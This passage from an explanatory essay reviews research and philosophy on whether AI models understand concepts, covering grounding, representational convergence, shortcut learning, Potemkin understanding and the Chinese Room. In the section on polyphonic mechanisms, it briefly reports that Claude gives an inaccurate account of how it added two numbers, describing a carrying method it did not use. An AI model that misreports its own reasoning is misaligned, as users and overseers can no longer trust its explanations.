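If Chalmers is right about the gaps, a text-only model should match people well on some aspects of a concept and badly on others. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* by comparing models' ratings of about 4,442 words with existing human ratings. These included how emotional a word is, how easy it is to picture, and how far people experience the thing it names through a particular sense or part of the body.

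The models were most like people on aspects that don't involve the senses or movement, less so on the senses, and least on movement. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where some of the researchers work, the study also compared the relations between words. "Pasta" and "roses" might get similar ratings for smell, but pasta is closer to noodles in taste and appearance. A model could therefore match people on a single rating and still get a word's relation to other words wrong. Models that had learned from images as well as text (GPT-4 and Gemini) were significantly more similar to people than those that had learned from text alone (GPT-3.5 and PaLM).

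This pattern roughly fits Chalmers's argument. For cats, we would expect a text-only model to do better on how pleasant people find a cat than on what they do with their hands when one sits down next to them. The comparison between models is less conclusive because GPT-4 was newer and generally more capable than GPT-3.5, so images may not account for all of the improvement.

Text carries some sensory information. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with the numbers that computers use for them, and it then produced suitable numbers for other colour names. It could do this only if it had already learned roughly how the colours are related. So a model that has never received an image can represent orange as closer to red than to green, presumably because people write about colours in ways that reflect this. Text probably contains less information about which muscles people use to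 stroke a cat, because they have less reason to write it down.

Odd-one-out tests compare whole concepts instead of collecting separate ratings. In 2025 Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from language models, covering 1,854 everyday objects. A text-only model received the objects' names, and a model that accepts images received pictures. The researchers could summarise each model's choices with 66 dimensions, many of which had an obvious meaning, such as whether a thing is an animal or a food. The objects also formed groups much like, though not exactly like, those in human judgments. The text-only model had evidently learned from reading that a cat is more like a dog than a toaster.

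### Do readers and viewers arrive at the same picture?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one shared representation of the world. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we see are shadows of a single deeper reality. If the hypothesis is right, it may matter little whether a network learned about cats from books or photographs.

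Their main measure compares neighbours. Take 1,024 pictures with captions, give the pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language model, and choose one picture of a cat. Find the ten pictures that the vision network places closest to it, and the ten captions that the language model places closest to its caption. Then count how many of the same items appear on both lists:

```
overlap  =  items on both lists / 10
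```

If three items appear on both lists, the overlap is 0.3. The score is the average overlap over all the pictures, and chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that better language models had more overlap with vision networks. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supported the hypothesis and reported that the similarities between the two kinds of network reflect subtle distinctions in human judgments.

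*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that these measurements can make networks look more alike just because the networks are bigger. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 24-layer network and a 32-layer network give 768 chances of a high score, and deeper networks give more. After correcting for such effects, Gröger and colleagues found little evidence that the overall arrangements converge, but the agreement about near neighbours remained.

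*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even this agreement is rough. A set of 1,024 pictures may contain only a handful of cats, so both networks match a cat to those few because nothing else is closer. With millions of pictures, the vision network's closest match can be a cat in exactly the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about a cat of the same breed. Both matches are reasonable, but they are no longer the same cat.

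The researchers tested this by keeping the same 1,024 items and searching for their nearest neighbours in larger collections. For one vision network and one language model, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million items. Pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language models, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. This suggests that the two kinds of network group items into similar broad categories but differ in the details.

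The disagreement could have arisen because short captions leave out a lot, so Koepke and colleagues gave the language models descriptions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement improved but stopped rising somewhere between 100 and 250 words. It reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two vision networks on a measure that ranks all the pictures by similarity, and 83% to 92% on a measure that mostly reflects broad differences.

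They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. In November 2026, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the trend returns with better captions. Across 21 language models, they measured the correlation between scores on a test of general knowledge and agreement with a vision network. It was 0.46 with short, noisy captions from Wikipedia and 0.66 with careful, human-written descriptions. Shortening those descriptions to a tenth of their length still left a correlation of 0.59, so the correlation apparently depended on how informative the captions were rather than how long. Scores on a test of mathematical reasoning showed no significant correlation with the agreement, perhaps because a network learns little about mathematics from images.

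In the same study, the overlap between separately trained vision and language networks rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. It even exceeded the overlap between the image and text halves of CLIP, which were trained explicitly to match. But Herbst and colleagues used sets of 1,024 pairs throughout, so their results don't resolve the objection about fine details.

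*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the disagreement arises because the hypothesis claims complete agreement, while overlap between neighbours is one of the weakest kinds of evidence for it. Two networks could give cats the same neighbours but arrange everything else differently.

Similarity also isn't the same as understanding. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with one another and found that untrained ones were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). An untrained model understands nothing, so a high score on this measure can come from a shared design. (It is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated by size, which may account for part of the difference.)

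Finding the same internal structure in two models also doesn't establish what that structure represents, according to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026). Suppose both models have a state that responds to cats and to foxes at dusk. The state could mean "cat", in which case its response to foxes is an error, or "cat or fox at dusk", in which case both responses are correct. The agreement between the models fits both readings equally well.

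### Models that read and see

A language model that accepts images combines the two halves of the concept, recognising cats and using facts about them. If a user shows it a photograph of a thin cat with a swollen belly and asks what might be wrong, the model can identify the cat, then suggest that it may be pregnant or have worms and should see a vet. The two-label classifier couldn't take that second step. The model also comes closer to Millikan's idea of a concept as an ability, because it can recognise a cat from its appearance or from a written description and apply the same facts in both cases.

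The results on neighbours suggest that training on both images and text can bring the two closer together. In Herbst and colleagues' comparison, a model designed to match images with text had the highest agreement between the two, above every pair of separate networks. It also had the best published results on benchmarks for finding the right picture or text. But adding images doesn't fix every weakness in vision, as the tests with animals hidden in landscapes showed.

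Philosophers disagree about how much the images add. Chalmers thinks it depends on whether a model has any sensory experience when it processes an image file. If it does, it might fully grasp "ginger". Otherwise, the images are only another kind of input. He also notes that versions of GPT-4 with and without images got nearly the same scores on written exams.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A model that receives pixels may learn only about patterns of pixels, and a language model that sends commands to a robot gains no new connection to the world just because the robot moves. They are more interested in recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, the robot's own position and its actions. In these systems, some internal states persist because they help the robot succeed.

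They add that the content of such states may not match human concepts. A robot vacuum cleaner trained to avoid pets would need an internal state that responds to cats. But if small dogs get out of the way as quickly as cats do, training would not require it to tell the two apart.

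## Do language models also give right answers for the wrong reasons?

A chatbot could correctly warn an owner not to give a cat milk without using anything it has learned about cats. In text, spurious features are words and sentence patterns rather than objects in a picture, such as sofas. If most questions in the training text that begin "Is it safe to give my cat" have the answer "no", a model can get those questions right by responding to the opening words alone, but it would also answer "no" when asked about water.

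### Words that give the answer away

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) found this kind of shortcut in BERT, a language model from 2018. Each question in the test gives a claim, a reason for it and two assumptions. The model must choose the assumption that lets the reason support the claim. In one question, the claim is that Google isn't a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect people to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

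BERT's best run got 77% right, close to the 80% average for people without training. But the wording contained clues to the right answer. In 64% of the questions, only one of the two assumptions contained the word "not", and that one was correct 61% of the time. When Niven and Kao removed the claims and reasons, so that there was no argument left to judge, BERT still got 71% right.

They then added a copy of each question with the claim reversed, which makes the other assumption the right one. After this change, no word in the assumptions favoured either answer. BERT's best score fell to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT had only 1,210 questions to learn from, so the result doesn't show what a language model could learn about arguments with more training data.

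McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied a similar shortcut in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right without using grammar by applying the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. In the training data, 2,158 examples fitted this rule and only 261 contradicted it. The rule fails if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but means that the judge paid the actor.

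Four models, including BERT, almost always answered that the second sentence followed from the first. When it didn't, most of their scores were below 10%, while guessing would have scored about 50%. Online volunteers got 76% of a sample of the questions right, and linguists got 97%. The volunteers were about as accurate when the second sentence followed as when it didn't, so they weren't using the models' rule.

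McCoy and colleagues largely fixed the problem by adding 30,000 examples of the same types to the training data, which made it about 8% larger. These exceptions helped much as photographs of outdoor cats help an image classifier learn about faces. BERT also improved on another team's questions, such as whether a famous and arrogant cat is nastier than a dog with glasses. But when McCoy's team left some kinds of sentence out of the extra examples, BERT sometimes got none of those right.

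### The sentence pattern as a clue

Later language models are much larger, but they can still learn to associate an answer with a sentence pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) report that a model answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The second question is nonsense, but it follows the same grammatical pattern as the first: an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb.

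For a controlled test, they further trained OLMo-2, an open language model, on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as which country a place is in, had its own sentence pattern. They then asked for the same facts in a pattern that had been used for a different kind of fact. The table gives the accuracy of the largest version, with 13 billion parameters.

| Wording | Usual pattern | Pattern from another kind of fact |
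|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Opposites | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same grammatical types | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84% | 50% |

Both columns required the same facts, so the drop from 94% to 40% comes from the pattern. In the usual pattern, replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference, which suggests that the meaning of those words had little influence on the answer. But random words usually stopped the model from giving the answer, so the pattern alone wasn't enough, and the Paris example is not typical of this experiment.

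Like the researchers who chose wolves on snow, Shaib and colleagues planted this shortcut on purpose. They also tested unmodified models on tasks such as judging whether a message is positive or negative. When they replaced some of the words with synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% in familiar patterns and 36% in unfamiliar ones. However, they counted a pattern as familiar for a question if the model had already answered that question correctly in that pattern, so some of the gap was inevitable. They call the GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know what data GPT-4o was trained on. They didn't test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

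### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables instead of five, seven and five. That person will also write haikus with the wrong number of syllables. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that a person can use the concept.

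To make this precise, let *x* be any definition or example connected with a concept, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if a person accepts it and 0 if not. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A small set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation *f* that a person might have,

```
f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S     implies     f = f*
```

A language model might interpret a concept in a way that no person would, so it could answer everything in *S* correctly and still get other cases wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

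"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When the models had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time both at writing an example to given requirements and at editing one. They were wrong about whether something was an example about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

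GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme. But when given a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third with "soft", and when asked, it said the two words don't rhyme. These models could explain a concept but still fail to use it, which is nearly the opposite of the problem with the two-label classifier, which could sort cats and dogs but not define them.

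Writing a sonnet is harder than defining one, and many people who can define one can't write one. The researchers give examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how well people did on the same tasks. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the mistakes in judging examples, although for psychology the answers counted as correct were experts' opinions about Reddit posts.

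In another test, each model produced an example of a concept and was then asked separately whether it really was one. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, about 1.5% of the time. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when the models graded their own answers to questions they had made up, so it isn't more consistent in general.

### The right grid from the wrong rule

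A model can also get the right answer by using a rule other than the one being tested. ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside" and "outside" or "same" and "different". Each puzzle shows how some coloured grids change, and the solver has to change a new grid in the same way. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports early scores of 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4.

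Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the puzzles to three reasoning models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid, and people judged whether the rule was correct. For some of the correct grids, the models gave rules that the puzzles' designers hadn't intended.

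Suppose every example keeps only the top object, which is also the only red one. The rules "keep the top object" and "keep the red object" both fit. If the new grid has the same coincidence, either rule produces the right answer, so a correct grid is weak evidence that the model used the idea of "top". Using an unintended rule isn't necessarily a mistake, since the examples may support it just as well.

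### Dogs with five legs

A model that has read about animals can answer questions about a picture from general knowledge, a shortcut that a plain image classifier lacks. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 23 birds and 68 mammals. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, how many legs each animal had. The models had made no mistakes with ordinary pictures but were right about only 2.12% of the altered ones, and 94.14% of their wrong answers gave the usual number of legs. People could count the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

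For ordinary photographs, it is sensible to rely on the usual number of legs. Suppose a model can tell four legs from five 95% of the time, and one dog photograph in a million shows five. If the model detects five legs, the odds that there really are five are still only about 19 in a million (0.95 / 0.05 = 19). A person would look again, and a careful count soon outweighs even those odds. Asking the models to double-check helped much less, raising their average accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points across all the study's pictures, which also included altered logos, flags and chessboards.

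When these models answer wrongly, they may, like the bird classifiers, have detected the right information but made too little use of it. Vo and colleagues examined a small open model and found that a linear probe could distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95% accuracy from the activity of its image network, and with 89% accuracy from the last layer of its language model. The complete model was right only about half the time, because it answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals.

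However, the probe may also have used a shortcut. The researchers made the five-legged animals by editing four-legged ones, so the probe could have detected traces of the editing instead of the extra leg. The complete model was also only about 66% accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five. General knowledge can't have misled it on that task, so it seems to be poor at counting as well.

GPT-5 and Grok-4, the newest models in the study, made similar mistakes. Both came out in 2025, and models from late 2026 may do better.

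### When a failed test is misleading

A model can fail a test of an ability it has. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by between 16 and 51 percentage points, depending on the setup, after the researchers gave it examples of animals with unusual numbers of legs. The same examples raised o4-mini's accuracy by only 2 to 8 points, partly because it sometimes generated text questioning whether they were correct.

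People make comparable mistakes. In one experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry played the violin. McCoy and colleagues mention this experiment because some of their own test sentences are confusing in the same way. We wouldn't conclude from this mistake that these readers don't know what a violin is. It seems less serious than a model's repeated failure to count to five, because most of them could presumably correct it on a second reading.

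Newer models often pass tests that older ones failed, so BERT's 2019 results are poor evidence about current systems. But a pass can also mislead, because questions similar to those in a published test may end up in the training data. McCoy and colleagues showed how much such examples can raise a score. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, who worked on the puzzle study, calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and recommends adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who also can't explain their answers.

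### What a proof shows

In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These successes are much harder to explain by shortcuts. BERT often chose the right multiple-choice answer for a bad reason, but a proof has to set out its reasons, and one bad step invalidates it. The systems also couldn't have memorised the proofs, because nobody had written them before.

On an ability-based account, this is strong evidence of understanding in those parts of mathematics. It also comes close to what Sellars called the game of giving and asking for reasons. A model-based account leaves the question of understanding more open, because a correct proof doesn't show how the system found it. The system might have tried thousands of ideas and discarded the ones that failed.

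None of this shows whether the same system understands cats. Chalmers's pure thinker could prove theorems about prime numbers without any concept of a cat. A system can also check its steps in mathematics, but it gets no signal from a photograph when it has miscounted the legs. Accuracy can differ widely even between closely related tasks. In Vo and colleagues' study, o3 correctly answered 43% of the counting questions about altered chessboards, but only 1% of those about altered animals.

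### Many mechanisms, one answer

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that such uneven results arise because a language model contains many mechanisms of varying quality, which work in parallel and together produce a single answer. They call this "polyphony", a term the philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin applied to novels in which no single point of view dominates.

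When Claude adds 36 and 59, for example, one pathway estimates that the answer is about 92, and another uses the last digits to determine that it ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. But if a user asks how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1, which it didn't use. The same problem could affect the puzzle study, since the rule a model states may not be the one that produced its grid.

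If several mechanisms contribute to an answer, a wrong answer can have several causes. The model may have no good mechanism for the task, or it may have one that the question doesn't activate. A good mechanism may also receive faulty information, be outweighed by worse ones, or need more intermediate steps than the model can take.

A small network learned to predict taxi routes in Manhattan, but some of its routes implied streets that couldn't exist. The researchers who trained it concluded that it was very far from having the true street map. According to Queloz and Beckmann, a later study recovered an accurate map from the network's activity and traced the errors to a weak signal for the taxi's position. Other models made mistakes matching brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

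A language model's correct answers are just as hard to interpret. Researchers trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using data in which certain actors' names were associated with positive or negative reviews. It classified the reviews reliably, but changing the actor's name often reversed its answer.

Queloz and Beckmann therefore disagree with Mancoridis and colleagues about the ABAB poem. GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise the mistake, so it had learned something about rhyme, but what it had learned didn't control what it wrote. We can't tell from the conversation alone whether a suitable mechanism for writing rhymes was missing, inactive or outweighed.

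Evidence from inside a model is also hard to interpret. Finding a crude rule of thumb or an inactive good mechanism doesn't prove that understanding is absent. Claude used a rough estimate as part of reaching exactly 95, and when one good mechanism is inactive, another may have taken over. Researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for the connections behind a single task and found several sets, with little overlap, that could each perform the task. Queloz and Beckmann call such an arrangement "polyphonic" rather than "fractured," Freeborn's term, because it can make a model more accurate and robust.

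Queloz and Beckmann accept that human brains also do many things at once, but they think people coordinate their abilities well enough for one ability to be good evidence of another. Someone who can explain how a cat differs from a fox can usually tell them apart, but researchers have to test each of a language model's abilities separately. As Beckmann and Queloz argued earlier, asking which mechanisms handle a particular task is more useful than asking whether language models as a class understand.

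On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if the case correctly activates "sound circuitry" and that circuitry controls the answer. Sound circuitry means mechanisms that reflect how the subject is really organised. Researchers can investigate whether a model understands in this sense, but most of the evidence so far comes from fairly small models, and nobody can trace everything that happens in the largest ones.

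### Deciding whether to trust an answer

Queloz and Beckmann argue that anyone who has to decide whether to trust a language model's answer will end up asking about understanding. They call this the reintroduction argument, and they direct it at people who would rather drop the word "understanding" and describe the model as a system that multiplies matrices or matches patterns.

Their example is a doctor who has asked a model about a puzzling case. Knowing that the model multiplies matrices can't help her decide whether to trust its diagnosis, because it does that whether the diagnosis is excellent or absurd. If she thinks of the model as matching patterns, she still has to know whether the patterns reflect the causes of the disease or only words that tend to appear together.

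Looking at the model's record instead wouldn't settle the matter, because a model could score 95% on a medical test by using shortcuts, and she consulted it because this case was unusual. Restricting the record to similar cases wouldn't solve the problem, because which cases are similar depends on what disease the patient has, and that is what she wants to find out.

So the doctor has to ask about the process that produced the answer. She might ask whether the answer would change if the causes of the illness were different, whether it would stay the same if the question were reworded, or whether it fits with the model's other answers about the disease. Philosophers have proposed each of these as a mark of understanding, so she is asking about understanding even if she never uses the word.

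In one medical case, researchers found some evidence that a language model gave a right answer for the right reason. They described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and severe pain to Claude 3.5 Haiku and had it choose another symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, as a doctor would, because they are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Inside the model, the patient's symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, and those activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a different diagnosis. This is a good reason to trust the model with that kind of case, but not with medicine in general.

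The reintroduction argument makes a strong case that users need to know whether a model's answers depend on the right things. It is less convincing as an argument that a model understands a concept if its answers do depend on the right things. Nobody thinks a thermometer understands fever, even though a doctor needs to know whether it responds to the patient's temperature or to the heat of the room.

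## Could a network pass every test and still not understand?

Researchers can answer many doubts about a network with a better test. If it might be recognizing cats by the sofas they sit on, for example, researchers can test it on photos of cats in other places. But some philosophers think that no test performance would show that a machine understands. Their reasons differ, and one objection can apply to a network even when another doesn't.

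### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980) wrote *Minds, brains, and programs* in response to a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People can tell that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention this. The program could make such inferences too, using stored information about restaurants, and some researchers thought it literally understood the stories. Searle called their view "strong AI".

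Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, one batch is a story, another contains questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are the answers. They are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning roughly as follows:

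1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

According to Searle, a program has only syntax, which is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape, and no semantics, which is what makes symbols stand for something. The example of the octopus on the telegraph cable raised a similar worry, but the octopus had never come across a coconut. Searle thinks that even contact with the world wouldn't help.

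The argument also applies to a cat classifier. Suppose Searle receives the 3,072 numbers that make up a small colour photograph, along with a book of the network's parameters. He multiplies, adds, replaces negative numbers with zero, and hands out a slip that reads "0" or "1". He could do this for years without learning that 0 means "cat". This is true however accurate the network is, so passing harder tests wouldn't refute the argument.

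Searle accepts that machines can think, because he considers the brain a machine that produces understanding through its biological and chemical properties. In his view, something made of other materials might also have the causal powers needed for understanding, but running the right program wouldn't be enough to provide them.

### The whole system

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer. He doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system, made up of him, the rule book, the notes and the stored symbols, does. Similarly, a person doing a cat classifier's multiplications wouldn't need to recognise cats. If anything recognises them, it is the whole network, whose parameters store what it learned from the training photographs.

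Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. To those who might say that a subsystem inside him understands it, Searle replies that this subsystem has only the rule that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", whereas the part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. He adds that if suitable inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

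Critics reply that memorising a system doesn't make Searle identical to it. If someone asks him in Chinese how tall he is or what he had for breakfast, the answers will come from the program and won't describe him. The philosopher David Cole infers that any understanding created by running the program would belong to someone other than Searle, so Searle's failure to understand would not be evidence against it. This seriously weakens Searle's argument, though it doesn't show that anyone in the room understands.

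Paul and Patricia Churchland think the room also misleads people about scale. They imagine someone who waves a magnet, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be an electromagnetic wave. Waving a magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is far too low to see. Doing a network's calculations by hand could mislead people in the same way. For the first layer alone, applying ten 5-by-5 filters to the small photograph takes 588,000 multiplications. At ten seconds each, Searle would need 68 days without a break.

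The Churchlands agree with Searle about programs that follow rules for symbols, but they are more hopeful about networks of simple connected units, like the brain. Searle makes no exception for such networks. He imagines a man opening and closing valves in water pipes arranged like the neurons of a Chinese speaker, and he thinks neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. An artificial neural network usually runs as a program on an ordinary computer, so his argument about programs applies to it too.

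### Adding a camera

Supporters of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room can't learn what "hamburger" means. But they argue that if it controlled a robot with a camera and arms, it might learn as a child does, by seeing and handling things. Searle answers that the camera would only supply more symbols. Without knowing it, he could be receiving digits from the robot's camera and handing out others that move its legs.

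In the adapted room, Searle already has the camera's output, because the 3,072 numbers are brightness values. If he shaded squares on paper to match them, he might recognise the cat. But he would be using his own eyes and concept of a cat, neither of which is in the rule book.

Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had ruled out only one kind of connection to the world, the kind that passes through a man who doesn't know what he is handling. Other kinds might still work. On Fodor's theory of concepts, a classifier's lawful connection with cats might be enough to make its output mean "cat", but that wouldn't give the network any more knowledge of cats.

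### An answer for every possible picture

Ned Block was one of the first to press the systems reply, but he has a different objection to judging machines by performance alone. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* considers the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. Because this view defines intelligence as a capacity, it can still count people as intelligent when they are paralysed or have reasons to act stupid.

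People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing all those in which the second speaker's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the user's second remark, it looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine could get through any hour-long conversation, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its replies, including any clever puns.

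The same method works for pictures. Block points out that an intelligent creature could have eyes that deliver grids of black and white dots, and that the number of possible grids is finite. The number of possible small colour photographs is also finite, though it has 7,400 digits. If people labelled every one of these photographs "cat", "dog" or "neither", the resulting table would have no gaps, unlike the LOOK-UP program for falling objects. It would match human judgement on unfamiliar backgrounds, silhouettes and adversarial examples, because people would already have labelled all of those pictures.

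The table is a serious problem for a purely ability-based account, because it labels pictures as reliably as the people who made it, under all conditions, but doesn't seem to understand anything. A model-based account can explain why. Nothing in the table represents ears, animals, or anything else that the pictures of cats have in common, and changing one entry would leave all the others unchanged.

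Block doesn't require a machine to work like a human brain. He would accept Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours, as long as they didn't work like the table. He compares his machine to Jones, a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant because of the grandmasters' skill, not his own.

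Someone who favours an ability-based account could reply that nobody will ever build such a table, because it would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, a number with about 80 digits. Among machines that could exist, success on a wide enough range of tests may always require a good internal model. This reasonably defends testing but concedes Block's main point, because it treats ability as evidence of understanding rather than as understanding itself.

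### Why a trained network is not a look-up table

A classifier with ten million parameters can't store a separate answer for every possible picture. It calculates all its answers from the same parameters, so changing one filter weight can affect its scores for an enormous number of pictures. Nobody wrote down its answers to new photographs in advance. Block himself says that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems could have intelligence of its own, even though people designed it.

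Queloz and Beckmann, who identify understanding with having a good mental model, offer a way to measure the difference. Such a model makes data easier to predict, so recording the data takes less space. Let L(D) be the number of bits needed to record some data, L(M) the number needed to describe a model, and L(D|M) the number needed to record whatever the model fails to predict. The model compresses the data if

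```
L(M) + L(D|M)  <  L(D)
```

A table of labels saves no space, because it contains every label. A network can save a lot of space, but only if it labels enough photographs. Suppose a network has a million 32-bit parameters and gives every correct label a probability of 0.98. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, recording a label takes 1 bit without the network and about 0.03 bits with it (−log₂ 0.98). After about 33 million photographs, the total saving exceeds the 32 million bits needed to store the parameters.

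Compression isn't enough for understanding cats, though, since a rule based on sofas also shortens the list of labels. Queloz and Beckmann illustrate this with the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. A stenographer could shorten the records with shorthand without learning anything about planets, whereas Johannes Kepler shortened them by discovering laws of planetary motion. Whether a network understands cats depends on whether it has captured something about cats or only about how people photograph them.

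Queloz and Beckmann also expect networks to develop what they call "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to explain or teach. People need to show others what they understand and pass it on, so they look for simple principles. Training that rewards only accurate predictions doesn't push a network toward such principles.

Block's objection therefore doesn't apply to a trained network with the right kind of internal processing, but Searle's still does, because his argument covers every program, whatever it calculates.

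### Does understanding have to feel like something?

Most people agree that Searle doesn't understand Chinese in the room. Chen and colleagues suggest that they agree partly because a Chinese speaker's experience would be different from his. Searle later described the argument as being about consciousness as well as meaning, and other philosophers have gone further. Terry Horgan, for instance, holds that a state can be about something in its own right only if it has a conscious character. But the original argument doesn't directly support the step from understanding to consciousness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

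David Bourget argues that grasping a thought is a matter of conscious experience. Someone who has never seen colours can believe that ripe tomatoes are red, but on his view they don't fully grasp what they believe.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the requirement with an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The daughter may use the word correctly and be able to define it, but according to Turner, she lacks the experience. Imagination may matter in a similar way. A person can know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still learn something from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn.

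But feeling love could be a way to acquire understanding rather than the understanding itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may be the only way to build an adequate internal model of love. In that case, understanding love would mean having the model, and a machine that could get the same model another way would understand love too.

The concept of a cat seems different from the concept of love. Love is at least partly a feeling, while a cat is an animal whether or not anyone feels anything about it. A person who has never stroked a cat is missing something, but we wouldn't say they don't know what a cat is. Bourget could still insist that grasping any thought about cats takes some conscious experience, but the example of love gives little support to that broader claim, because the example depends on love being a feeling.

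A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the broader claim harder to accept. Suppose someone hears "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" and answers "12", but has the conscious experience of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If experience determines what people understand, this person misunderstood the question but still answered it correctly. Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein would say the private experience is irrelevant, because people learn and teach language through their responses.

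In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) argues that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. Masley uses Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be someone, and access consciousness, which means that information is available to many parts of a mind at once. Where understanding does need consciousness, Masley thinks it needs only access consciousness, and that current AI models can have what is required. The two-label classifier would still fall short, because its "cat" score is available only for choosing a label.

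Masley also compares thinking to lifting. At one time only people and animals lifted things, but nobody now objects to saying that a forklift lifts a crate. The comparison works if understanding, like lifting, is defined by what it enables a system to do. Searle would deny that understanding can be defined this way, so the example is unlikely to persuade him.

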